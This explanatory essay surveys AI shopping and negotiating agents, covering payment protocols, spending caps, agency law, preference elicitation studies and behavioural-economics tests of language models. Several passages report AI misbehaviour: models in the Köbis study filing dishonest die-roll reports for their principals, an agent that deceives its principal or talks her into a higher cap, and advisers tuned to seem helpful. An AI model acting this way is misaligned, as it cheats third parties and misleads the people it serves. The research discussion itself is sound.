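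OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles one purchase at a time. After the principal approves a purchase, the agent's platform sends her card details and an *allowance* to the seller's payment provider and gets a token back. The platform passes the token to the seller, who uses it to charge her. Under the protocol's *Delegate payment* rules, the allowance specifies one seller, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. One sample request has a maximum of 5,000 cents, the same as the office's 50-dollar limit.

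| Limit | AP2 mandate | Agentic Commerce Protocol token |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one purchase | Minimum and maximum | Maximum |
| Total over several purchases | Budget for the mandate | None, because a token pays only once |
| Sellers | A list | One seller |
| Items | A list with quantities | One checkout session |
| Time | Expiry, payment dates, frequency | Expiry |

The token has no equivalent of an open mandate, so 200 purchases require 200 tokens. Neither protocol makes a purchase reversible. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller and its payment provider.

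### The standards in late 2026

Both protocols are new. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and in April 2026 donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2 came out at the same time and added support for purchases made while the principal is away, though The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a pre-release. The documentation still described version 0.2 in August. The newest Agentic Commerce Protocol specification that Stripe listed in May 2026 dated from 17 April.

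Shoppers have been slow to buy this way. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that users completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site, and that Walmart ended the pilot. OpenAI then shifted towards sellers' own apps, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (Khaama Press, 2026).

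In November 2026, OpenAI tried again with a payment tool for its agents, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The principal reviews the items and the total before approving each purchase, so the agent searches but makes no delegated choice in the strict sense. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance within spending limits, product categories and time periods. Buyers keep their card's usual protections, such as those against defective goods, but these may not help someone whose agent bought a good coat that she didn't want.

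PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make the competing protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). A principal whose agent pays through two separate systems has to set limits in both, and could lose as much as the two limits combined.

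### Paying for results

People who favour limits also draw on the economics of employment, where an employer often can't watch what a worker does. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, and one standard remedy is to tie pay to results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate it with a gold miner who can work hard or shirk. Hard work costs the miner 10 dollars' worth of effort and raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. With a bonus $b$ for a good find, he works hard if

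$$\tfrac{2}{3}b-10\ge\tfrac{1}{3}b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\ge 30.$$

A good find is worth 2,000 dollars to the employer and a bad one 500, so hard work raises the average find from 1,000 to 1,500 dollars. The bonus costs her 20 dollars on average. (Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at 100 dollars, which doesn't follow from their own figures, but the argument still works.)

A principal is in a similar position when she can't tell whether her agent compared twenty shops or one. But a language model has no use for 30 dollars, so she would have to pay the bonus to the company that provides the agent. This gives the company a reason to make the agent search harder, but only to improve results that she can measure. If she pays a share of the savings, the company earns the most from an agent that buys cheap printers, even if they break after a year.

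Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this difficulty to an incomplete contract. Neither a contract nor a training reward covers every situation, so even when agents optimise something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". People rely on shared norms and the value of staying on good terms to fill the gaps in their contracts. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that do the same, but don't claim to have an answer.

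### Loyalty, care and authority

The law already has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. In common-law countries, a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which forbids secret commissions from the other side, and a duty of care, which requires ordinary competence and diligence. The duty of loyalty would forbid a shopping agent from secretly steering the principal towards shops that pay the agent's provider. The duty of care might require the agent to check the return policy before ordering. But software can't currently owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so courts or legislators would have to place both duties on a person or company, most plausibly the provider.

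Agency law also helps determine when a bad purchase binds the principal. Hadfield and Koh explain that she is liable for what her agent does within its *actual* authority, which is what she allowed, or its *apparent* authority, which is what the other side could reasonably believe she allowed. Suppose she privately tells the agent to spend less than $500, and it orders a printer for $900. A seller who saw only an agent with a valid card might be able to hold her to the order. If the payment system requires a signed mandate, the seller would find it harder to argue that the agent seemed to have unlimited authority.

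Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing rules are enough for agents with instructions as broad as "go make $1 million". The law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. One solution would be to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. Another would be to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. But a limit that protects the principal doesn't necessarily protect the people her agent deals with. An agent with $500 of its own could do $5,000 worth of damage, and whoever it harmed would bear most of the loss.

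They also suggest that agents may need a form of occupational licence before they work in fields such as law or finance, and that some may have to trade only on approved platforms. Nenad Tomasev and colleagues apply limits to whole markets in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They describe a "sandbox economy" of trading agents, which can be more or less separate from the human economy. A firm boundary would give losses inside such a market fewer ways to spread, roughly as a spending cap limits the losses one agent can cause.

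### Agents that don't respond to incentives

A bonus works only if the agent, or whoever shapes its behaviour, responds to it, and language models may not respond to incentives as the theory assumes. Rauba and colleagues raise this objection and point out that even people often fail to maximise utility. They reply that economists assume rationality to make complicated behaviour easier to analyse. They think the assumption suits language models better than people, because developers explicitly train and deploy the models to optimise an objective.

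This reply is inadequate because a model may not pursue the objective it was trained on. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to play as a self-interested person would, it still rejected offers in the ultimatum game that would have earned it more than rejecting them. Contracts that pay for results therefore need testing on the particular agent or provider they are meant to motivate.

Their distinction between two kinds of rule makes a better defence. In *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested players, a decision rule $x$ determines which outcomes can happen and a transfer rule $m$ sets rewards and penalties. If agent $i$ has private information $\theta_i$, its payoff is

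$$v_i=u_i(x,\theta_i)+m_i.$$

A bonus changes $m_i$, so it has no effect if the agent doesn't care about the bonus. A spending cap changes $x$ by removing some possible outcomes, even if the agent picks at random. It also constrains an agent that wants to deceive its principal, although such an agent might try to persuade her to raise the cap. The objection is therefore serious for payment by results but hardly affects caps and mandates.

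### Bad choices within the limits

The mandate for the gold sneakers leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. The agent can either buy one named product from one shop for at most 200 dollars within an hour or fail to buy it. The principal can foresee both outcomes without knowing anything about the model, even if its preferences are circular, but she has also made most of the choices herself.

The instruction "Keep the office kitchen stocked for up to 500 dollars a month" saves her much more work but leaves many more decisions to the agent. One agent might spend the 500 dollars on food that the office would have paid 600 for, while another might spend it on tea for an office of coffee drinkers. Both would stay within the cap and buy from allowed sellers. She could exclude the tea by listing acceptable products, but only if she had foreseen the problem. If she later disputes the purchase,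 the seller can produce her signed mandate as evidence that she allowed it.

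## The view that the principal's wishes are the harder problem

The agent that fills a kitchen with tea for coffee drinkers can pass GARP, get every price right and stay within its signed mandate. Some researchers think this kind of failure is the main difficulty with delegation. They think it is harder to give software the right aim than to make it pursue an aim consistently, because principals describe their wishes badly and sometimes have no settled wishes.

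### An agent that misreads the menu

An agent can go wrong before it applies its preferences. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an agent that first interprets a menu and then picks its favourite option from what it takes the menu to contain. In the paper's example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature and gets one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the agent's idea of that literature is broader than hers. She sees the recommendation but not the interpretation behind it.

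If the menu is $S$, the agent reads it as $I(S)$ and picks the best option in $I(S)$ according to a fixed ranking. The reading may leave options out or include options that aren't on the menu. The model requires only that it be *monotonic*:

$$S\subseteq T\;\Rightarrow\; I(S)\subseteq I(T).$$

In other words, adding options to a menu never makes the agent lose sight of an option it already had in view.

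This lets an observer infer part of the agent's ranking. Suppose an agent orders a brass hinge from a short list, and a steel hinge from a longer list that includes everything on the short one. The agent had brass in view in the short list, so it must also have had it in view in the longer one. It therefore ranks steel above brass. Under the acyclicity condition, which Kops and Tsakas call *No Shifted Cycles*, such inferences cannot form a circle. They prove that an agent's choices meet this condition exactly when some monotonic reading and some strict ranking could together have produced them.

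The condition is easy to meet. Suppose an agent misreads "plastic hinge" as "brass hinge". It orders steel whenever steel is on the list and brass otherwise, even when the list offers only plastic. Its choices meet the condition and show that it ranks steel above brass, but they don't show where it ranks plastic. If plastic is its favourite, a principal who wants plastic hinges only has to correct its reading, but if plastic is its least favourite, she would still get steel after correcting it.

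*Double monotonicity* adds the converse requirement, so that $I(S)\subseteq I(T)$ exactly when $S\subseteq T$. The agent that reads plastic as brass fails this because it treats two different one-item lists as the same. Kops and Tsakas show that the only misreading still possible is a relabelling, in which the agent swaps the options' identities without merging or dropping any. In their three-option example, recast with hinges, the agent and the principal both prefer steel to brass and brass to plastic, but the agent takes steel for brass, brass for plastic and plastic for steel.

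| Menu | Agent reads it as | Agent orders | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Brass | Brass | No |
| Brass | Plastic | Plastic | No |
| Plastic | Steel | Steel | No |
| Steel, brass | Brass, plastic | Brass | Yes |
| Brass, plastic | Plastic, steel | Steel | No |
| Steel, plastic | Brass, steel | Steel | Yes |
| All three | All three | Steel | Yes |

The agent orders brass when steel is also available, and then orders steel from the full menu. A tester who saw only those two orders would call the agent's preferences contradictory and might retrain them, even though they match the principal's exactly. If double monotonicity holds, the tester can find the real fault by offering each hinge alone and recording what the agent orders. Those orders reveal the relabelling, and the remaining choices then reveal the ranking.

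To guarantee a correct reading, Kops and Tsakas also require that interpreting an already interpreted menu change nothing. The only relabelling that meets this requirement is the one that leaves every option as it is. The agent's choices then satisfy the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if it picks steel when brass is available, it never picks brass when steel is available. (The axiom as they write it needs a supplement. An agent that orders steel from every list, including lists without steel, also satisfies it, so the tester must separately check that the agent picks something on the menu.)

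Once the interpretation is settled, the principal can at least compare the agent's ranking with her own. But the theory assumes that the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu, and Kops and Tsakas leave random choice to future work.

### Telling an agent what it needs to hear

A principal may also have a reason to misstate her wishes on purpose. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model people who consult an AI system before they act. If $a$ stands for everyone's actions, $\omega$ for the facts of the situation and $\tau$ for the transcript of the conversation, the payoffs are

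$$\text{user: }u(a,\omega)-c(\tau),\qquad \text{AI: }v(\tau,\omega),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the conversation to the user. Her action $a$ doesn't appear in the AI's payoff. Developers evaluate an adviser on how helpful its advice seems during the conversation, while the user cares about how her decision turns out.

An adviser built to seem helpful may therefore emphasize a surprising feature of a product, even when that feature is a poor guide to the product as a whole. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case where the adviser gives only accurate information and a rational user still gains nothing from it.

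The paper's other main example is a search. The user knows what she values but relies on the AI to know which options exist. The AI doesn't know her values, so she reports a utility function $u'$, which may differ from her true one, and the AI returns the option $x$ that maximises $u'(x)-\gamma(x)$. The developer uses the penalty $\gamma$ to steer the AI away from results that the developer considers problematic.

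Suppose a traveller gives a flight with a tight connection a utility of 80 and a direct flight 60, and the developer has set a penalty of 30 on tight connections. If she reports honestly, the agent scores the connecting flight at 50 and returns the direct one. If she knew the penalty, she could add 30 to her report for every tight connection and always get the flight she prefers. If she knows only that the agent avoids such flights, she might add 60 instead. This works while the good connection is available. But if the only connecting flight is a tight one that she values at 40, the agent scores it at 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 and returns it instead of the direct flight, so she loses 20 points of utility.

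This framework mostly describes advice, because the user can still veto the result. A user who delegates the decision loses that veto, so the exaggeration leads directly to a booking.

### Past choices and written instructions

Most principals aren't strategic about what they tell an agent, but they may still be unclear. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. They had 267 adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would judge the agents against these choices.

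For each person, the researchers set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one that saw the 13 earlier choices and one that saw only the written instructions. Any of the agents' decisions could determine the person's bonus, so people had good reason to write carefully.

| What the prediction used | Share of the person's new choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
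| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard expected utility formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person already matched 65 per cent, so the instructions added only six points and the earlier choices nine. Just two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions, but only if they came from the more difficult questions rather than easy ones, such as a choice between lotteries with very different average payoffs.

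The result for Claude's descriptions suggests that language itself isn't the obstacle. Claude averaged 1,546 characters per description, compared with 239 for the participants. It also used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than people's own, but it reached 74 per cent when it used Claude's.

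Results varied widely between participants. The agent given past choices did better for 46 per cent of them, the agent given instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. Letting each principal decide how to instruct her agent would therefore not reliably get her the more accurate one.

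A principal could supply both kinds of information, but it is unclear which the agent should follow when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time. Two firms using different models could therefore give their agents identical files on the same person and get different choices, even if the models had the same default attitude to risk.

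None of these agents matched much more than three quarters of the choices. Part of the shortfall may come from participants changing their minds, which the measure counts as the agent's mistake. The experiment also covers only lotteries with stated odds. Outside the laboratory, past choices can also mislead an agent when they conflict with the principal's instructions. For example, someone who orders takeaway every night may ask her agent to buy vegetables. Ellis and Huang mention impatience and the wish to look good as reasons for such conflicts, and acknowledge that it may then be unclear what the principal truly prefers.

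### When agents bargain for people

The quality of a principal's instructions can affect how much money she gets from a negotiation. In 2025, Imas, Lee and Misra set up an experimental marketplace in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that then negotiated for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that the outcomes varied more than in negotiations between people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds that the experiment used the same model throughout, and that the agents' results reflected and amplified differences between the people who instructed them.

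One plausible explanation is that a person can notice and recover from a bad start in a face-to-face negotiation, whereas a flaw in a prompt affects the whole negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations between language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the competition identified prompting strategy as a central driver of the results.

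Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that the choice of model matters more. In December 2025, the company had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each employee's agent then had 100 dollars to spend in an online marketplace, where the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and people brought in the goods.

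The researchers also ran three versions whose trades nobody carried out. In two of them, they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

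Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues, but the effect of asking prices partly reconciles the two. The numbers in an instruction may matter much more than its tone. Alternatively, the people who asked for more may have owned better things.

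The participants didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it.

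But these results are also consistent with people not caring much about the difference. One participant had told Claude that he was dealing with coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". Someone like that might be happy to sell a colleague a bike cheaply. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how ordinary customers would feel.

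The agents sometimes had very little information about their principals. One bought its principal a snowboard that matched his taste but was useless to him because he already owned that exact model.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured this gap in knowledge. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agents tried to predict the rankings. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

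When the researchers reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is compatible with the finding about information, because a stronger model can get more in a trade but may still leave its principal with a book she doesn't want to read.

### Vague goals and dishonest agents

Some principals leave their wishes vague because a clear instruction would be embarrassing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and when they could only set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than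 four in five let it cheat to some degree.

A person who chooses "maximise profit" never has to type "report a six when you see a two". People were more honest when they had to give explicit rules, presumably because cheating then meant spelling out the lie. A firm could likewise avoid spelling out anything dishonest by telling its sales agent to raise revenue and not asking how.

Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with human agents who received instructions in ordinary language. The models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest requests. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

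This complicates the idea that a good agent does what its principal wants. The machines in these experiments often matched their principals' wishes quite well, which left whoever paid for the false reports worse off.

### Whether a ranking is the right thing to aim for

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 philosophy paper. They argue that AI developers shouldn't take anyone's preferences as the target, whether those of a single user or of humanity as a whole. In their view, preferences capture people's values poorly, and expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that the theory is too strict a standard of rationality, because a rational person can have values that can't be measured on a common scale.

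Suppose a business owner has to choose between supplier A, with whom she has worked happily for ten years, and supplier B, who would save her 5,000 dollars a year. She can't say which is better. If she were indifferent, saving another 50 dollars would make her choose B, but it doesn't. She neither prefers one supplier nor considers them equal, so her preferences are incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because it would have to rate the suppliers equally or rate one higher. An agent with complete preferences will choose a supplier anyway, and its consistent behaviour will hide that she hadn't made up her mind.

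One traditional argument for completeness is that gaps in a ranking allow money pumps. An agent that holds B's offer with the extra 50 dollars might swap it for A's offer, because the agent ranks neither above the other. It might then swap A's offer for B's original one and end up 50 dollars worse off. The agent can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. But this makes it somewhat less predictable, because an observer has to know what the agent held earlier to forecast what it will do next.

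Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A purchasing agent might refuse kickbacks and disclose conflicts of interest, whatever its principal prefers. Such standards would address the cheating in Köbis and colleagues' experiments better than following the principal's wishes more closely would. But they mostly rule options out, and the agent still has to choose among the rest. It might have to decide, without guidance from any professional code, whether sleeping until eight is worth another 100 dollars on a plane ticket.

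Defenders of rational choice can reply that they use consistency as a check, not as the goal. Buchanan and Foster first test whether a model has a stable preference, and they accept that a stable preference may still be wrong for the principal's task. Andrews likewise intends his penalties for contradictions to supplement other training. Failing a consistency check is much more informative than passing it. If an agent books flight A over flight B today and B over A tomorrow, with nothing else changed, at least one booking was wrong for any principal who strictly prefers one of them.

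That reply works well for reversals caused by the order of a list, which no principal wants. It is weaker for the axioms of expected utility, because many principals break those themselves. Ellis and Huang tested for the pattern in the airline compensation example, where someone prefers a sure 100 dollars to a likely 150 but switches once both are unlikely. Three quarters of participants showed at least one such reversal or a closely related one. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with past choices.

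An agent that perfectly matched these people's choices would have to violate expected utility too. Economists have long disagreed about whether it should. Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of subjective expected utility, made such choices himself when the French economist Maurice Allais presented him with a similar problem. On reflection, Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer, while Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. An agent can't tell from its principal's past choices whether she would agree with Savage or Allais, so it would have to ask her.

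### Caution about unknown odds

Defenders can also weaken the axioms to allow a dislike of unknown odds, which subjective expected utility rules out. Suppose a new supplier has no delivery record. An agent would rather win 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads than win 100 dollars if the supplier delivers late. It also prefers the coin to winning 100 dollars if the supplier delivers on time. Subjective expected utility requires the agent to have a single probability of lateness, but the first choice implies that this probability is below one half and the second implies that it is above.

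Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a weaker set of axioms allows such choices. Their agent has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probabilities that it considers possible, and values each option $f$ by its lowest expected utility across that set:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Here $s$ runs over the ways things could turn out. If the agent thinks the chance of lateness could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and utility equals dollars, either bet on the supplier is worth 30 and the coin is worth 50, so the agent prefers the coin both times. It still ranks every option without cycles, so a tester can check the ranking for contradictions without penalising the agent's caution.

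This caution can be expensive when offers arrive one at a time. Suppose someone offers the agent each of the two bets on the supplier for 40 dollars. The agent values each bet at 30 dollars, so it turns down both if it considers them separately. Together the bets cost 80 dollars and always pay 100, so the agent misses a certain profit of 20 dollars. An agent that evaluates the two offers together will buy both.

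## Whether greater capability brings more consistent choices

Language models often dislike unknown odds, which can make an agent refuse two bets that are worth taking together. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a classic test of this dislike in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. The four most advanced large models each avoided the unknown odds in all 100 attempts.

Results like this have led some people to think that capability and consistency conflict. This could mean that greater capability leaves some inconsistencies unchanged, that it adds inconsistencies that weaker models don't have, or that developers can make models more consistent only by making them less capable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

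### Right answers and human answers

Bini and colleagues asked each model sixteen questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases, repeating each question 100 times at temperature 0.5. Ten questions were about beliefs and had right answers. They tested for biases such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads) and base rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). The other six were about preferences, such as how to weigh losses against gains. The researchers called an answer rational if it fitted expected utility and Bayes' rule, human-like if it was irrational in the way most people are, and "other" if it was neither.

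For each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the researchers compared a large recent model with a smaller one of the same generation and with an older one. Google's large recent model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Among the other large recent models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight questions each and Llama 3 70B on five.

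On preferences, by contrast, newer and larger Claude models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. The results below for the four large recent models show the percentage of rational answers before the slash and of human-like answers after it.

| Bias tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
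|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about gains, reckless about losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Weighing losses more than gains | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Distorting probabilities | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging part of a decision in isolation | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Impatience that fades with distance | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

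The answers were very repeatable. In 15 of the 24 cells, all 100 answers were rational or all 100 were human-like. Someone who had seen a few of Gemini's answers could have predicted most of the rest, including the irrational ones, as long as the wording stayed the same.

The question in the top row is an example of the kind of contradiction involved. In one version, the model receives 1,000 dollars, then chooses between another 500 for certain and a coin toss for another 1,000. In the other, it receives 2,000 dollars, then chooses between losing 500 for certain and a coin toss that could cost it 1,000.

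| | Total with the sure option | Total with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 1,000, then gain | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Start with 2,000, then lose | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 |

Both versions offer the same final sums, so an agent that chooses based on how much money it ends up with should make the same choice in both. Three of the four large models took the sure 500 in the first version and gambled in the second. If a firm's agent does this, describing a discount as an avoided surcharge could change its decision.

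### How far the human answers support a conflict

On preference questions, newer models gave significantly fewer rational answers and significantly more human-like ones than older models from the same company. Larger models also gave significantly fewer rational answers than smaller ones, but their increase in human-like answers wasn't statistically significant. These results are the best evidence that greater capability can make choices less consistent, because they compare stronger and weaker models on the same questions.

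Comparing the models by size is also a poor way to compare them by ability. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but their table gives GPT-4o the higher score on the MMLU exam, 88.7 against 86.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro beats its smaller version by less than a point. Comparing generations works better, since GPT-4 scored 86.5 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 70.

Six questions are a small sample, even if each is repeated many times. Some answers classed as "irrational" are also ones a principal might want. For example, a cautious person can deliberately avoid unknown odds, and theorists have axioms that allow it. On the coin-toss question, the researchers count only choosing the sure option in both versions as rational. An agent that gambled both times would be just as consistent, but its answers would be classed as "other". So the questions partly measure whether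 a model has the preferences that economists consider normal.

The company that made a model mattered about as much as any other factor. Google's models were 23 percentage points less likely than OpenAI's to answer the preference questions rationally, and Meta's were 25 points less likely to answer the belief questions rationally. Bini and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the trend towards human-like preferences comes from training on human feedback, in which people reward the answers they like. If they are right, newer models became more human-like because of how companies trained them, and ability as such had little to do with it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied a related link in 2024, between training a model on human ethical standards and its attitude to financial risk.

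All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found that describing a gamble as a gain or a loss had little effect on reasoning models' choices. That finding doesn't show that newer models would answer the coin-toss question consistently, because one option in those gambles always had a higher average payoff. In the coin-toss question, both options are worth 500 dollars on average, so a model that calculates the averages has to break the tie some other way and might choose differently in the two versions.

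This evidence is also consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models rarely have preference cycles. A model can rank all the options without cycles both when a prompt describes them as gains and when it describes them as losses, even if the two rankings conflict.

### Forecasts and share charts

Bini and colleagues repeated the comparison with two tasks closer to business. In one, the models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next two, then saw another value and forecast again, for five rounds. Each value followed the rule

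$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\text{noise},$$

where $\rho$ says how much of a deviation from average persists. Suppose a café sells 50 cups more than usual this week and $\rho$ is 0.2. The best forecast for next week is 10 cups more than usual. A forecaster who believes that $\rho$ is 0.6 will expect 30 and order too much coffee.

People tend to make this mistake, especially when $\rho$ is low, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value. (Llama couldn't read charts.) The larger models did worse when they were told the exact form of the rule, but people don't.

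The larger models also seemed to go wrong when forecasting five steps ahead, but the error may be trivial. The researchers calculated the $\rho$ implied by a model's forecasts by taking the fifth root of how strongly those forecasts followed the latest value. In the café, the correct forecast for five weeks ahead is 0.016 cups above average. A forecast of half a cup above average would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.4, twice the true value, even though the two forecasts differ by less than half a cup.

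In the other task, models saw charts of 1,000 shares and decided how much of a 1,000-unit endowment to invest in each. Human investors put more money into shares whose eye-catching days were good ones, even when the overall return was the same. The larger models did this more than the smaller ones, although OpenAI's models showed no significant difference on one of the two measures. This is a clearer case of greater ability bringing an unwanted habit than the dislike of unknown odds is, because a retirement saver would presumably not want her agent to invest this way.

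### Telling a model to be rational

Telling the models to be rational reduced these biases only slightly. Bini and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the increase on beliefs was only marginally significant. Asking the model to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

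These effects are small, given that large models often gave human-like answers to a preference question more than half the time. The researchers then tried longer prompts on the first three questions in the table. Adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility didn't help. The recipe told the model to list the possible final levels of wealth, assign each a utility, weight each utility by its probability, and add the results. When another prompt summarized the best-known human biases and told the model to avoid them, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20.

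Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but the format of the answers may also matter. Their template required the choice first, then a confidence level, then an explanation of fewer than 50 words, and allowed no other comments. Unless the model did hidden calculations, it had to choose before taking any of the four steps. The recipe might work better with a model that writes out the calculation before it chooses.

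The researchers also asked each model whether it had reasoned intuitively or analytically. The rational-investor sentence raised the share of "analytical" answers by 11.4 percentage points, and choices labeled analytical were more often rational. But a model that has already chosen the rational option may label its reasoning analytical to match that choice, so the label is poor evidence of how it reached the choice.

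### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested a newer set of twelve models in June 2026, including GPT-4o from 2024, Google's Gemma 4, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models and required a single-token choice between portfolios. Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, which is the kind of question with a right answer. The other scores varied more. (The scale $k$ is how far the log of a model's odds moves when one portfolio becomes a point of return better than the other.)

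| Model | Scale $k$ | Risk aversion $\beta$ | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
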